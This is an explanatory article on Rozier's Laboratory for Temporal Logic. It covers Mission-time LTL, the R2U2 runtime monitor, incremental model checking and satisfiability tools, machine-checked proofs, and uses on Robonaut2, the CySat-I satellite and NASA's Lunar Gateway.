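# Kristin Yvonne Rozier's Laboratory for Temporal Logic: its research, its students and its influence on aerospace verification

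## The laboratory, its logic and its runtime monitor

Kristin Yvonne Rozier heads the Laboratory for Temporal Logic, an aerospace engineering research group at Iowa State University. The group works on formal methods, which are mathematically precise ways to state what a system must do and check that it does it, and applies them mainly to aircraft, spacecraft and robots. Rozier has a doctorate from Rice University and spent 14 years as a research scientist at NASA, first at Langley Research Center (2001 to 2008) and then at Ames Research Center (2008 to 2014), according to Iowa State University's *Kristin Yvonne Rozier, Ph.D*. She then spent three semesters at the University of Cincinnati before moving to Iowa State in the autumn of 2016. She is now an associate professor in four departments, which Iowa State University's *Kristin Yvonne Rozier* lists as aerospace engineering, computer science,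 mathematics, and electrical and computer engineering.

The laboratory checks systems both during design and in operation. In *CAREER*, a poster for the US National Science Foundation, Rozier (2021) separates two problems: analysing at design time how fleets behave in a shared airspace, and monitoring the health of a single unmanned aerial system (UAS, a drone with its control equipment) while it flies. For the first problem, the group uses model checking, which automatically and exhaustively checks a design model against a specification (a requirement written in a language that a computer can process). It also uses satisfiability checking, which tests whether any behaviour could meet the specification and so exposes requirements that contradict each other. The second problem calls for runtime verification, which checks what the system actually does against the specification. NASA and the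 National Science Foundation have funded much of this work. The foundation's CAREER award, on drones in the national airspace, began at Cincinnati in February 2016 (Rozier, 2017, *CAREER*) and still supported the group's work at Iowa State in 2020. NASA added an Early Career Faculty award in 2016, for which Rozier proposed a health monitor for rovers, small satellites and drones on other planets in *Multi-Platform, Multi-Architecture Runtime Verification of Autonomous Space Systems*.

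### Requirements about time

Most requirements on an aircraft cover a span of time. In *Towards Real-time, On-board, Hardware-supported Sensor and Software Health Management*, Schumann, Rozier and colleagues sorted the requirements for one experimental NASA drone into three kinds. Value checks test whether a reading is within its range, relationships link one sensor's readings to another's, and flight rules come from regulators or from the mission. A typical flight rule requires the aircraft to reach 600 feet within five minutes of takeoff. Value checks can also involve time. The battery, for example, can safely deliver more than 50 amperes, but for no longer than 60 seconds. Checking either rule takes more than a single reading of the altitude or the current, because the result depends on which events happened, in what order and how far apart.

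Such a check uses a trace, the recorded sequence of a system's states, with one state for each time step. Each state lists the basic statements that are true at that step, for example "altitude is at least 600 feet". Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines these statements with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators such as "always" and "eventually". Because "eventually" has no deadline, watching a live system can never show that a requirement such as "a reply eventually comes" has failed, since the reply might still come later.

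Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic (MLTL) removes that difficulty by working on finite traces and giving every temporal operator an interval of whole time steps. Kosaian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL*, set out the definitions. At step i of a trace, with both ends of the interval included:

- `G[a,b] p` ("globally") holds if p is true at every step from i+a to i+b.
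- `F[a,b] p` ("future") holds if p is true at one or more of those steps.
- `p U[a,b] q` ("until") holds if q is true at some step in that range and p is true at every step from i+a up to the one before it.

A fourth operator, "release", is the dual of "until". If the trace stops before step i+a, "globally" counts as true, while "future" and "until" count as false. MLTL's "until" differs from the one in metric temporal logic over the natural numbers, where p has to hold from the current step onwards. In MLTL, p has to hold only from the start of the interval, so the value of p at the first two steps doesn't affect `p U[2,5] q`.

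Bounded intervals suit missions because missions end and because engineers already plan them that way. Kosaian and colleagues point out that aerospace teams commonly draw their requirements as labelled timelines. The steps have no fixed unit, so a designer can let one step stand for a second or for a tick of the system clock. The bounds also make designers specify timing that English can leave ambiguous. Rozier and Schumann (2017), in *R2U2*, give the rule that pitching up for 20 seconds should make the aircraft climb within two seconds, which could mean two seconds from the start of the manoeuvre or from its end. They write the core of the rule as `G[0,20] (pitching up) → F[0,2] (climbing)`, counted in seconds. Both intervals start from the same instant, so the formula requires a climb within two seconds of the start. An engineer who meant within two seconds of the end would have to write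 `F[20,22]`.

### One rule on one trace

A simpler rule is that whenever the flight computer sends a command, an acknowledgement follows within 3 steps. In MLTL this becomes `cmd → F[0,3] ack`. The arrow means "if ... then", so the formula is true at any step without a command. The formula needs no symbol for "whenever" because a runtime monitor evaluates it afresh at every step. A "globally" operator spanning the mission could also express "whenever", but the monitor could then report "true" only once the mission was over. The table shows the rule evaluated over eight steps with two commands and one acknowledgement.

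| Step | cmd | ack | Verdicts that come out at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | true for step 0 |
| 1 | yes | no | none |
| 2 | no | no | none |
| 3 | no | yes | true for steps 1 to 3 |
| 4 | yes | no | none |
| 5 | no | no | none |
| 6 | no | no | none |
| 7 | no | no | false for step 4, true for steps 5 to 7 |

The command at step 1 must be acknowledged by step 4. The acknowledgement arrives at step 3, so the verdict for step 1 is known to be true one step before the deadline. The command at step 4 is never acknowledged, but its verdict remains undecided at steps 5 and 6 because an acknowledgement at step 7 would still be in time. The verdict becomes false only when step 7 passes without one, and no monitor could report the failure sooner, however fast its hardware.

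The verdict for step 2 appears only at step 3, even though no command went out at step 2 and the formula is plainly true there. This delay comes from the monitor rather than the logic. In the procedure that Kempa, Zhang and colleagues published in *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*, each part of the monitor takes its inputs in time order, so the verdict for step 2 has to wait until step 1 is settled.

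One could also state the rule looking backwards: if a command went out exactly 3 steps ago, an acknowledgement has come since. The group's monitor also accepts past-time operators of this kind, as Aurandt, Rozier and Jones describe in *R2U2 Playground* (2025). The backward version finds the missing acknowledgement at step 7, like the forward version, and never has to wait for later steps to give a verdict. But it confirms the first command at step 4, one step later than the forward version. That delay may matter for a controller that must hold its next action until the last one succeeds.

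### How R2U2 computes the verdicts

The monitor is R2U2, the Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit, which the group designed for systems with little computing power to spare. It does not read formulas directly. An engineer writes the specification as text, and a separate program, the Configuration Compiler for Property Organization (C2PO), breaks it into a syntax tree. The acknowledgement rule has the arrow at the root of its tree. One branch leads to `cmd` and the other to `F[0,3]`, which has `ack` beneath it. C2PO then walks through the tree and emits short instructions in the style of assembly language, parts before wholes. Aurandt and colleagues show such output for a formula of similar size. For the present rule it amounts to this:

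```
n0   load cmd
n1   load ack
n2   F[0,3] of n1
n3   n0 → n2
```

C2PO packs the instructions into a binary file that R2U2 loads. In the hardware version, engineers can change a requirement by sending a new binary, without rebuilding the circuit. Rozier and Schumann contrast their method with the more usual one, which translates a formula into an automaton, a machine of states and transitions.

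At every time step, R2U2 runs the instructions in order. Each node writes its results to its own queue as pairs of a verdict and a time. The pair (true, 3) means "true at every step since the last pair, through step 3". When a new verdict equals the previous one, the monitor overwrites the old time and uses no extra space. Each queue is a ring of memory slots with one write position and a separate read position for each parent node, so several formulas can share one result.

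At step 3 of the trace, n1 outputs true for `ack`. This makes `F[0,3] ack` true at steps 0 to 3, so n2 outputs (true, 3). Node n3 can now resolve the pending command from step 1 and outputs (true, 3), which covers steps 1 to 3. At step 7, `ack` has been false for four steps in a row, so n2 outputs (false, 4), whose time stamp is three steps behind the current step. There was a command at step 4, so n3 also outputs (false, 4). There were no commands at steps 5 to 7, so n3 then outputs (true, 7) without further results from n2.

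Node n2 does this without storing the last four values of `ack`. In Kempa and colleagues' algorithm for "globally", the node stores little more than the step at which the current run of true values began. The algorithm for "future" works the same way with true and false exchanged. The monitor does have to store `cmd`, because n3 cannot use each value until n2 has produced its result for the same step.

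### How much memory a formula needs

Kempa and colleagues work out that storage in advance from what they call propagation delay, the time between the arrival of a state and the moment when the verdict for it settles. Every node has a best case and a worst case. For a basic statement such as `cmd` both are zero. "Globally" and "future" add the lower end of their interval to the best case and the upper end to the worst. A node that joins two branches with "and" or "or" takes the smaller of the two best cases and the larger of the two worst, and the arrow behaves like "or". The number of queue slots for a node g is then

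slots(g) = max(W − B, 0) + 1

where W is the largest worst-case delay among the siblings of g (the other nodes under the same parent) and B is the best-case delay of g itself. A node without siblings needs one slot.

| Node | Best delay | Worst delay | Worst delay of sibling | Slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cmd` | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| `ack` | 0 | 0 | no sibling | 1 |
| `F[0,3] ack` | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
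| whole rule | 0 | 3 | no sibling | 1 |

The four slots for `cmd` hold its value at the step in question and at the three steps after it. This is the worst case, in which `cmd` flips at every step and merging equal neighbours saves nothing. Two slots would have been enough for the trace above. The table treats "future" and the arrow as single nodes, but the version of R2U2 that Kempa and colleagues built in 2020 had native code only for "not", "and", "globally" and "until". The rule can be written with those as `¬(cmd ∧ G[0,3] ¬ack)`, which adds two nodes with one slot each, and `cmd` still needs four.

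Under the rule, a deadline can require far more memory than the length of the formula suggests. With 300 steps instead of 3, the tree keeps its shape but `cmd` needs 301 slots. An engineer can often avoid most of this increase by choosing a coarser time step. A three-second deadline takes 301 slots at 100 steps per second and 4 at one step per second, but the coarser step makes verdicts slower and less precise.

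Queue size would matter little on a desktop computer, where a program that runs short of memory can request more. Flight software usually avoids such requests because they can fail or take an unpredictable time, and certifiers want to see the software's worst case beforehand. If a queue were too small, new values would overwrite old ones before the parent node had read them, and the monitor could go on producing wrong verdicts instead of crashing. Sizing each queue for the longest possible wait prevents this and lets a software monitor reserve all its memory before the mission starts. On a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, the queues share a fixed number of memory blocks with the instructions and variables, so the slot count helps engineers tell whether a new requirement will fit before they transmit it to a spacecraft.

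Rozier and Schumann named the monitor after three properties they required of it. "Responsive" means that it detects a change in a verdict within a tight time limit that engineers know in advance, which is three steps for the acknowledgement rule. "Realizable" means that it can express a range of requirements and is easy to move between platforms or mission stages. "Unobtrusive" means that the monitor must not change the host system's behavior, disrupt its timing or certification, or exhaust its weight, power and bandwidth budgets. The strictness of this last property depends on the host. R2U2 could only read from one drone's data bus because the drone already had flight certification, while a later NASA operating system for drones also let the monitor publish messages.

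### Origins at NASA

The core of this design is older than the laboratory. R2U2 began in 2013 as a collaboration at NASA Ames between Rozier, who then worked there, Johann Schumann, who worked there for the contractor SGT, and Thomas Reinbacher of the Vienna University of Technology. Rozier and Schumann trace it to the wish for a health monitor that could meet flight certification rules, then-recent progress in runtime verification, and an earlier NASA system that diagnosed software faults with Bayesian networks, which are models that infer likely causes from uncertain evidence. The 2013 paper by Schumann and colleagues already names unobtrusiveness and responsiveness as properties the monitor needs. It also explains that the team did not adopt an existing tool because most algorithms that could handle requirements about the future were designed for powerful computers, far beyond the size,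 weight and power limits of the drone they had in mind.

*Temporal-Logic Based Runtime Observer Pairs for System Health Management of Real-Time Systems* (Reinbacher, Rozier and Schumann, 2014) supplied the temporal part. Kosaian and colleagues also credit it with first naming MLTL, as R2U2's input language. The "pairs" in its title are two monitors for each formula. One reports a verdict as soon as the evidence allows, like the monitor in the example above. The other reports at every step and may report "maybe", as it would at steps 1 and 4 of the example. *Runtime Observer Pairs and Bayesian Network Reasoners On-board FPGAs* (Geist, Rozier and Schumann, 2014) combined these monitors with Bayesian networks on a chip, so that a pattern of verdicts could indicate a probable fault. A 2014 seedling grant from NASA's aeronautics research institute supported the first hardware version.

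The logic, the early verdicts and the three requirements in the name thus all date from Rozier's NASA years, and her collaborators there share the credit for them. The 2014 design used ordinary first-in, first-out queues. In 2020 Kempa and colleagues, all at Iowa State, rewrote the future-time operators around the shared queues used now, after the most compact configuration of the older monitor had proved too large for the chip in a robot's knee.

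## Proofs and benchmark experiments

R2U2 needs a running system or a log from one. Much of the laboratory's other work deals only with models and formulas, so the evidence for it comes from proofs and timed runs on ordinary computers. In the timed runs below, each algorithm's designers also chose the benchmarks and ran the comparison.

### Checking many designs at once

Early in a project, engineers often have many candidate designs, and each combination of choices gives another model to check. *Model Checking at Scale* (Gario, Cimatti and colleagues, including Rozier, 2016) analysed the 1,620 designs for an automated air traffic control system that were most relevant to NASA. The team found both known and new problematic configurations, and NASA's system designers validated the results.

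Candidate designs tend to overlap, so checking each one from scratch repeats much of the work. In 2017, Rohit Dureja and Rozier's *FuseIC3* presented an algorithm that reuses results from one design when checking the next. It extends IC3, a model-checking algorithm for safety properties, which require that the system never enter some bad state.

IC3 keeps a series of "frames" instead of listing the reachable states one by one. Frame i contains every state that the system can reach in i steps or fewer, and possibly others. Each frame is a list of clauses such as "x or y", and a state belongs to the frame if it satisfies all of them. When the newest frame contains a bad state, IC3 works backwards to check whether the system can reach it. If so, IC3 returns the path as a counterexample; otherwise, it adds clauses that exclude the state. Once two neighbouring frames become equal, their states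 form an invariant, a set that the system can never leave. Since this set contains no bad state, the property holds.

Ordinary IC3 discards all this before it starts on the next design. FuseIC3 first tests whether the old invariant or counterexample still works for the new design, which takes very little time. If neither does, it repairs the old frames one at a time. For example, a frame might contain the clause "x or y", while the new design can reach a state where x and y are both false and z is true. The clause now excludes a reachable state, so FuseIC3 might weaken it to "x or y or z". It then removes any unnecessary added terms. If no added term helps, it drops the clause and keeps the rest of the frame. Dureja and Rozier prove that a repaired frame contains every state that the new design can reach in one step from the frame before it, so a poor repair can waste time but can't cause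 FuseIC3 to report an unsafe design as safe.

For the main experiment, they checked all 1,620 NASA designs against 34 safety properties, timing each property separately. They also used circuits from a 2015 hardware model-checking competition and seven designs for a Boeing wheel brake. The table compares FuseIC3 with plain IC3. Its ratios of total times and both averages for the wheel brake were calculated from the published times.

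| Benchmark | Plain IC3, total minutes | FuseIC3, total minutes | Ratio of totals | Median speedup | Mean speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA air traffic control, 34 properties | 2,503 | 1,684 | 1.49 | 1.75 | 5.48 |
| Altered competition circuits, 91 sets | 1,025 | 545 | 1.88 | 1.75 | 3.18 |
| Boeing wheel brake, 7 designs | 91 | 85 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.09 |

On the NASA designs, the mean of 5.48 is three times the median because a few properties ran many times faster. The ratio of total times is below even the median, so the very large speedups must come from properties that took little of the total time. An engineer running the whole batch would save nearly 14 of 42 hours of machine time, about a third, which is useful but far less than a fivefold gain. In the later journal version, *Incremental design-space model checking via reusable reachable state approximations*, Dureja and Rozier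 also identify six of the 34 properties for which plain IC3 was faster. The designs pass or fail those properties trivially, so saving and reloading earlier results only adds overhead.

The other two benchmarks show how much the gain depends on similarity between designs. Dureja and Rozier made each set of circuits by taking one original and randomly changing 1% of its assignments, 200 times over, which guarantees close relatives. The wheel brake experiment tested reuse between properties, with several hundred checked in random order on each design, and there the advantage almost disappeared. One of the seven designs even took slightly longer. (The published table gives a median speedup of 1.11 for the wheel brake, but the median of its seven ratios is 1.08.)

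FuseIC3 also beat an earlier incremental version of IC3 from an IBM model checker. Dureja and Rozier had to reimplement that version from its published description, so IBM's original might do better or worse. Their abstract reports a mean speedup of 3.67 over it and a median of 1.72, but the mean comes from the NASA designs, where the median was 1.34, and the median of 1.72 comes from the circuits.

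FuseIC3 also runs faster when it checks similar designs one after another. In the journal version, Dureja and Rozier sort the NASA designs this way, which takes about 30 minutes and raises the median speedup over plain IC3 to 2.23 and the mean to 6.89. For the wheel brake, they group similar properties and check each group in one run. This cuts FuseIC3's total time from about 85 minutes to about 34, mainly because it needs fewer runs.

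Their 2018 method, D3, reduces the number of checks before any model checker starts. It describes all the designs as one model with switches. If one switch's setting makes a second switch irrelevant, the designs that differ only in the second switch behave identically, and one check covers them all. D3 also looks for pairs of requirements where any design that meets the first must also meet the second. It finds these pairs by satisfiability checking, since p implies q exactly when no trace satisfies "p and not q".

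Unlike FuseIC3, D3 accepts any requirement in LTL and works with off-the-shelf model checkers. On the NASA designs with 191 requirements, it reduced the 1,620 models to 1,028 and checked a median of 129 requirements on each. The whole process was 4.0 times faster than checking every pair of model and requirement. But the preparation saves time only for large batches, in this case above about 120 designs. For the wheel brake, finding the links between requirements took around 50 minutes per design, much longer than checking them all.

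### Finding contradictory requirements

A model checker can reveal a badly written requirement by giving a strange result on a model. Runtime verification has no model, so the monitor depends entirely on the formula being right. Suppose one requirement keeps a valve closed from step 0 through step 10, `G[0,10] closed`, and another requires it to open at some point between steps 5 and 8, `F[5,8] ¬closed`. Each is sensible alone, but no trace can satisfy both, and a monitor for the pair would raise an alarm on every flight. Satisfiability checking finds such conflicts beforehand. Checking the negation of each requirement also helps, because a formula whose negation is unsatisfiable is true on every trace and can never catch a fault.

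MLTL had no complete satisfiability checker until 2019, when Jianwen Li, Moshe Vardi and Rozier wrote translations from MLTL into the inputs of four kinds of existing solver. Two translations produce formulas, one in ordinary LTL and the other in a version of LTL for finite traces. The third produces a model for the model checker nuXmv, built so that any counterexample nuXmv finds is a trace that satisfies the original formula. The fourth produces input for an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints.

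Long intervals are the main difficulty. `F[0,100000] p` is only a few characters longer than `F[0,9] p`, but the translations into LTL have to spell out the interval step by step. The result grows in proportion to the largest bound, so adding one digit to a bound can make the translated formula ten times longer. The difficulty comes from the problem itself as well as the method, because Li, Vardi and Rozier proved that MLTL satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve in exponential time.

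If every interval starts at 0, the problem drops to PSPACE-complete, the same class as ordinary LTL, because one constraint can make another redundant. A solver that has to satisfy both `F[0,5] p` and `F[0,8] p` can discard the second, because satisfying the first also satisfies it. With `F[2,5] p` and `F[4,8] p`, it has to keep track of both.

The SMT translation treats p as a function from step numbers to true or false, so it can shorten the long formula to "there is a step i from 0 to 100,000 at which p(i) is true" instead of listing every step. A larger bound changes only a number in this statement. In the experiments, this translation with the solver Z3 scaled best as formulas and intervals grew, though the nuXmv translation could be faster on intervals below 100 steps. nuXmv would be a reasonable first choice for the acknowledgement rule with its 3-step deadline, and Z3 would be if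 the deadline were 300 steps.

The benchmarks limit how far these results generalise. Li, Vardi and Rozier generated 10,000 random formulas with bounds of up to 100, and another 500 in which every interval started at 0. They also took 63 requirements from NASA and Boeing projects, but these were in LTL and had no deadlines, so they added random intervals with maximum bounds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Engineers tend to choose deadlines that relate to each other, such as a retry period and a timeout several times longer, and formulas with such deadlines might be easier or harder to solve than those with random ones. The choice of intervals matters because their length determined which translation did best.

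A newer approach stores a formula's truth values in a bit vector, a row of bits that a computer handles as one unit. Pourhashem Kallehbasti, Rossi and Baresi used bit vectors to check LTL formulas with SMT solvers in *On How Bit-Vector Logic Can Help Verify LTL-based Specifications*. Johannsen, Jones and colleagues (2025) then applied the idea to MLTL in *Scalable MLTL Runtime Monitoring and Satisfiability via Bit-Vector Encoding*.

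The eight-step trace from the acknowledgement example shows why bit vectors suit bounded intervals. The acknowledgement came at step 3, so the row for `ack` is 00010000, with step 0 on the left. Shifting the row left by one place and combining it with the original using "or" gives 00110000, the row for `F[0,1] ack`. Shifting that row by two places and combining again gives 11110000, the row for `F[0,3] ack`. Each round doubles the length of the interval, so an interval of 1,024 steps needs ten rounds. The same calculation can serve both purposes in the paper's title. A monitor would fill in the `ack` row from the recorded trace and treat the last three bits of the result as provisional until later steps arrive, while a satisfiability solver would treat the bits of `ack` as unknowns and search for values that make the formula true.

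### Making the monitor smaller

A monitor also needs fewer computing resources if the compiler finds a better way to write the same requirement. R2U2's queues let several formulas read one result, so the monitor needs to evaluate a part shared by two requirements only once. Compiler writers call this common subexpression elimination. It works only where the shared part has the same form in both places, and it doesn't simplify formulas that need a lot of resources.

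Rewriting can save far more. An engineer who requires two readings to stay in range for 300 steps might write `G[0,300] p ∧ G[0,300] q`. Either "globally" may settle up to 300 steps after the other, so each needs 301 slots by the slot formula in the previous section. With one slot each for `p`, `q` and the whole formula, the total is 605. The equivalent formula `G[0,300] (p ∧ q)` needs 4.

This rewrite is easy to spot, but others conflict. If another requirement also uses `G[0,300] p`, for example, the monitor has to compute that part anyway, and merging it here may save less. A compiler that applies one rule at a time and discards the old version can produce a poor result because of an early choice. Equality saturation, a technique from compiler research, keeps all the versions it finds in one compact graph and selects the best at the end. Johannsen and Rozier (2026) apply it to MLTL in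 *Shrinking Mission-time LTL Runtime Monitors with Equality Saturation*. For R2U2 on a small chip, the best version would be the one that uses the fewest slots.

### Machine-checked proofs

Every such rewrite depends on two formulas meaning exactly the same thing, including at the end of a trace, where intuition is least reliable. Kosaian and colleagues wrote the definitions of MLTL in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if each step follows from its logical rules. They proved a library of basic equivalences, then turned to formula progression, an algorithm that reads a trace one state at a time and rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. For example, `F[0,3] ack` becomes "true" if the first state has an acknowledgement and `F[0,2] ack` if it doesn't.

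Li and Rozier introduced the algorithm in *MLTL benchmark generation via formula progression* (2018) to generate test cases for runtime monitors. Each test case consists of a formula, a trace and the correct answer. They argued that monitors had been poorly tested against each other because such test cases were scarce. Their paper supported the algorithm with three theorems and a corollary, but checking these in Isabelle/HOL showed that two of the theorems and the corollary were false as stated.

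The errors concern short traces. According to one of the theorems, a trace satisfies a formula exactly when progression reduces the formula to "true". A single-state trace is a counterexample for `G[1,3] p`. It ends before the interval begins, so it satisfies the formula by definition, but progression leaves `G[0,2] p`, which isn't equivalent to "true". According to the corollary, a trace that satisfies a formula still satisfies it after any further states are added. The same example refutes this, because adding three states without p makes the formula false.

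Kosaian and colleagues give the exact condition for both statements to hold: the trace must have at least as many states as the formula's computation length. This length is the number of states that is always enough to decide whether the formula holds, and it is 4 for both `G[1,3] p` and `F[0,3] ack`. The other faulty theorem, about splitting a trace in two, fails when the first part is the whole trace. Kosaian and colleagues also had to define the computation length of the constants "true" and "false", which earlier work had omitted. The argument for the first of the two theorems took 6 lines in the 2018 paper and about 1,000 in Isabelle/HOL.

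The algorithm itself did not change. A flight log is normally much longer than any formula's computation length, so the mistakes would rarely affect a real mission. They could matter more for the original purpose, since a generator that used very short traces might attach wrong answers to its test cases and make a correct monitor appear faulty.

Wang, Kosaian and Rozier (2025), in *Formally Verifying a Transformation from MLTL Formulas to Regular Expressions*, used the same library to check WEST, an earlier tool that Wang and Rozier had helped to write. WEST converts a formula into patterns that show engineers which traces satisfy it. For `F[0,1] p` the patterns are "1", where p is true at the first step, and "S,1", where p can have either value at the first step and is true at the second. The proof that the patterns match the formula makes up most of the development, which is about 7,400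 lines long. The team used Isabelle/HOL to generate a program from the verified algorithm, then used that program to test two handwritten versions of WEST. The generated program ran nearly as fast overall as the optimised handwritten version. Rosentrater, Wang and colleagues, in *Language Partitioning for Mission-Time Linear Temporal Logic*, likewise used Isabelle/HOL to prove the correctness of a new algorithm that divides up the set of traces satisfying a formula, then generated code from it and ran experiments with that code.

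These proofs cover the logic and the tools around the monitor but not R2U2's own code, so a mistake in how it handles a queue could still produce a wrong verdict for a correct formula. Two monitors from other research groups, VeriMon and Vydra, connect proof and monitoring code directly. Wang and colleagues describe both as coming from code that Isabelle/HOL generated from formal developments, though for logics other than MLTL. Kosaian and colleagues hope to link their library to both monitors. With a proven translation between the logics, engineers could run R2U2 and one of these monitors on the same log, and any disagreement would point to a fault in one of the programs.

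## Use on aircraft, spacecraft and robots

In *R2U2 Playground*, Aurandt and colleagues list six systems on which R2U2 was "successfully deployed on-board". The six include NASA's Robonaut2 robot, the control software for NASA's Lunar Gateway space station, a student rocket and a small satellite, CySat-I. Rozier gave a similar list in a 2024 keynote abstract. "On-board" seems to mean that the monitor runs on the system's own computer or chip, which could happen in a laboratory. The cases appear to differ in what was actually done.

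| System | What happened | Class |
|---|---|---|
| NASA drones | Developers report fault detection during flight | Flown |
| CySat-I satellite | Recovered from injected faults in mock launches; R2U2's operation in orbit unconfirmed | Real hardware on the ground |
| Robonaut2 | Told faults apart in recordings fed through real hardware | Real hardware on the ground, with replayed data |
| Lunar Gateway | NASA built R2U2 into the control software, then stopped work on the station | Selected for a future mission |
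| Nova Somnium rocket | Team wrote specifications after a crash | Retrospective study |
| High-altitude balloon | Group studied its telemetry | Probably recorded data |
| Drone traffic management | R2U2 found a timing fault in a flight plan | Unclear |
| Japanese satellite | Space agency asked how to embed R2U2 | Planned; flight unconfirmed |

The best evidence of R2U2's use in flight comes from drones. Rozier and Schumann report in *R2U2 in Space* that it has been shown to detect faults on unmanned aircraft during flight. The group also says R2U2 flew on NASA's S1000, an eight-rotor drone. The public record is fullest for a robot, a satellite and a space station, but none of these three cases provides a confirmed result from space.

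### Robonaut2's knee joint

Robonaut2 is a humanoid robot that NASA sent to the International Space Station to work alongside astronauts. Its leg joints contain springs, and the robot limits its force by measuring how far each spring twists. On the station, the joints' position sensors sometimes started up with readings about 2.1 radians (120 degrees) off. The control system treated the error as a dangerous force, so the robot froze mid-task until ground controllers found the cause. Kempa and colleagues wanted R2U2 to distinguish between a fault in the first position sensor, a fault in the second, and no fault.

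NASA would not launch new hardware for the monitor. The robot's engineers asked for it to go on the FPGA beside the knee, which already handled all the joint's sensor data. Changing that chip would not invalidate the certification of the flight code on the microcontroller next to it. After its queues were redesigned, R2U2 fitted into the chip's unused space. It raised logic cell use from 51% to 80% and memory block use from 2 to 27 out of 32, so memory was the tighter limit.

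The team had no recording of the fault yet, so it based the first specification on the engineers' description. If the two position sensors differed by more than 1 radian, the specification treated as faulty the one that disagreed with a third sensor, the motor's encoder. Then a Robonaut2 on Earth developed the same fault, and the recording showed the encoder jumping to 998 radians, or nearly 159 full turns. Neither position sensor could match that reading, so this voting method could not identify the faulty one.

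The team rewrote the specification to treat the encoder's jump as the sign of a fault. They divided the position sensors' range into six regions, each about 1.05 radians wide, and wrote one formula per region for each sensor. For the first sensor and region n, the formula is:

`(a_n ∧ ¬e) ∧ G[1,2] (¬a_n ∧ e) → fault in sensor 1`

Here `a_n` means that the sensor reads a position in region n, and `e` means that the encoder reads more than 100 radians. The formula blames the sensor if it leaves its region just as the encoder goes out of range, and both conditions last for two steps. A false jump of 2.1 radians is twice the width of a region, so it always ends in a different one. A healthy sensor should stay where it is, because the fault occurs only when the robot switches on a parked joint. (The published formulas contain two apparent slips. The region boundaries cover only half the range,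 and the formula for the second sensor tests the first sensor's region.)

The new version needed 196 queue slots, compared with 29 for the first, but sharing repeated parts between formulas reduced this to 142. A satisfiability checker confirmed that the formulas were not true on every trace. Kempa and colleagues then played the recorded faults through Robonaut2 hardware on loan from NASA. R2U2 detected the fault and raised no false alarms during normal operation. They also ran R2U2 live on the robot and changed its specifications without stopping the machine.

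These tests, all done on the ground, are good evidence that the monitor fits the chip and keeps up with the joint. They are weaker evidence that the diagnosis is reliable, because the formulas had already been revised using the same recordings and the paper describes no second set.

### CySat-I

R2U2 only had to identify the fault on Robonaut2, but its verdicts also triggered repairs on CySat-I, a satellite built by Iowa State students that measures 10 by 10 by 30 centimetres. About a quarter of such small satellites fail, and the electrical power system contributes to roughly a third of the failures. In *Runtime Verification Triggers Real-time, Autonomous Fault Recovery on the CySat-I*, Aurandt, Jones and Rozier therefore wrote 22 specifications for the power system, based on its manuals and the mission's requirements.

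One rule, which comes from the space station that releases the satellites, allows only the power system and the on-board computer to be on for the first 30 minutes. Another requires the radio's 3.3-volt supply to be on whenever the radio is enabled after that. Other rules use counters. For example, if the count of communication errors between the computer and the power system has risen since the previous step, the computer resets the connection.

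Every five seconds, the on-board computer reads the power system's status, passes it to R2U2 and collects any false verdicts. Each false verdict starts a recovery action the team chose in advance. A brief fault could begin and end between two readings, but a counter would still record it. R2U2 does not track the 30-minute limit. The computer's own code decides when each rule applies and ignores verdicts outside that period, so part of each requirement depends on ordinary software rather than on the monitor.

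The team tested the system in mock launches with the satellite's real electronics, using the power system manufacturer's control program to switch supplies and subsystems on or off at the wrong time. CySat-I recovered from eight different faults without error. R2U2 also found a possible error, not planted by the team, in how the manufacturer's firmware monitored low voltage, and the manufacturer began a deeper investigation. That discovery is stronger evidence of R2U2's usefulness than the eight recoveries, because the team had chosen both the faults and the remedies for those.

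The team planned to launch in October 2022. According to *CYSAT-1*, an entry in SatNOGS's public satellite database, the satellite launched on 4 August 2024, left the space station on 9 October and re-entered the atmosphere on 14 January 2025. It is unclear whether it worked during those 97 days. In a radio forum thread, *ISS CubeSat Deployment NRCSD#28 (Voyager Space/Nanoracks)*, people trying to reach CySat-I did not know whether it had received their command. They suggested that low voltage might have put its power system into a safe mode, in which it would not transmit until the batteries recharged. Another participant later used a more powerful transmitter to repeat the command to deploy the antenna.

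If the low-voltage explanation was right, the monitor may not have been able to help. The satellite would have rebooted after recharging, so its computer and R2U2 were presumably off until then. There is no data from orbit, so the evidence for automatic recovery on CySat-I comes from the mock launches.

### The Lunar Gateway

Gateway was to be a small space station orbiting the Moon, uncrewed for long periods. Its top-level control software, the Vehicle System Manager, would run the station's schedule, allocate resources and respond to faults. *Gateway Autonomy for Enabling Deep Space Exploration*, by Anderson and Badger, describes a final version that could operate for up to 21 days without ground support, even if something failed.

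In *Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture*, Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger explain why NASA's team wanted runtime verification. Flight software usually compares current values with fixed limits, which often causes trouble. On a SpaceX flight in November 2020, for example, three sensors on propellant heaters reported out-of-range values. The heaters were working, but the limit was too cautious. A monitor that also uses a signal's history can detect trends and is less sensitive to noise.

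The team evaluated many tools and judged three mature enough to consider for Gateway: R2U2, NASA Langley's Copilot 3, and LOLA, which came from work for the German space agency. The team did not announce a selection in its 2021 paper. Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier cite that paper when they report, in *Improving Usability and Trust in Real-Time Verification*, that NASA chose R2U2. They attribute the choice mainly to R2U2's unobtrusive design, its record on other systems and its open C code, which works with NASA's standard flight software framework.

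NASA's team confirmed the choice in *Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager* (2023). Dabney, Badger and Rajagopal describe R2U2 as part of the manager, with a component that sends it telemetry and responds to its verdicts. Each requirement is a contract that pairs an assumption with a guarantee that must hold whenever the assumption does. Although they call their results preliminary, their work is the best evidence that engineers outside the laboratory found R2U2 useful, because they compared it with competing tools and wrote about it themselves.

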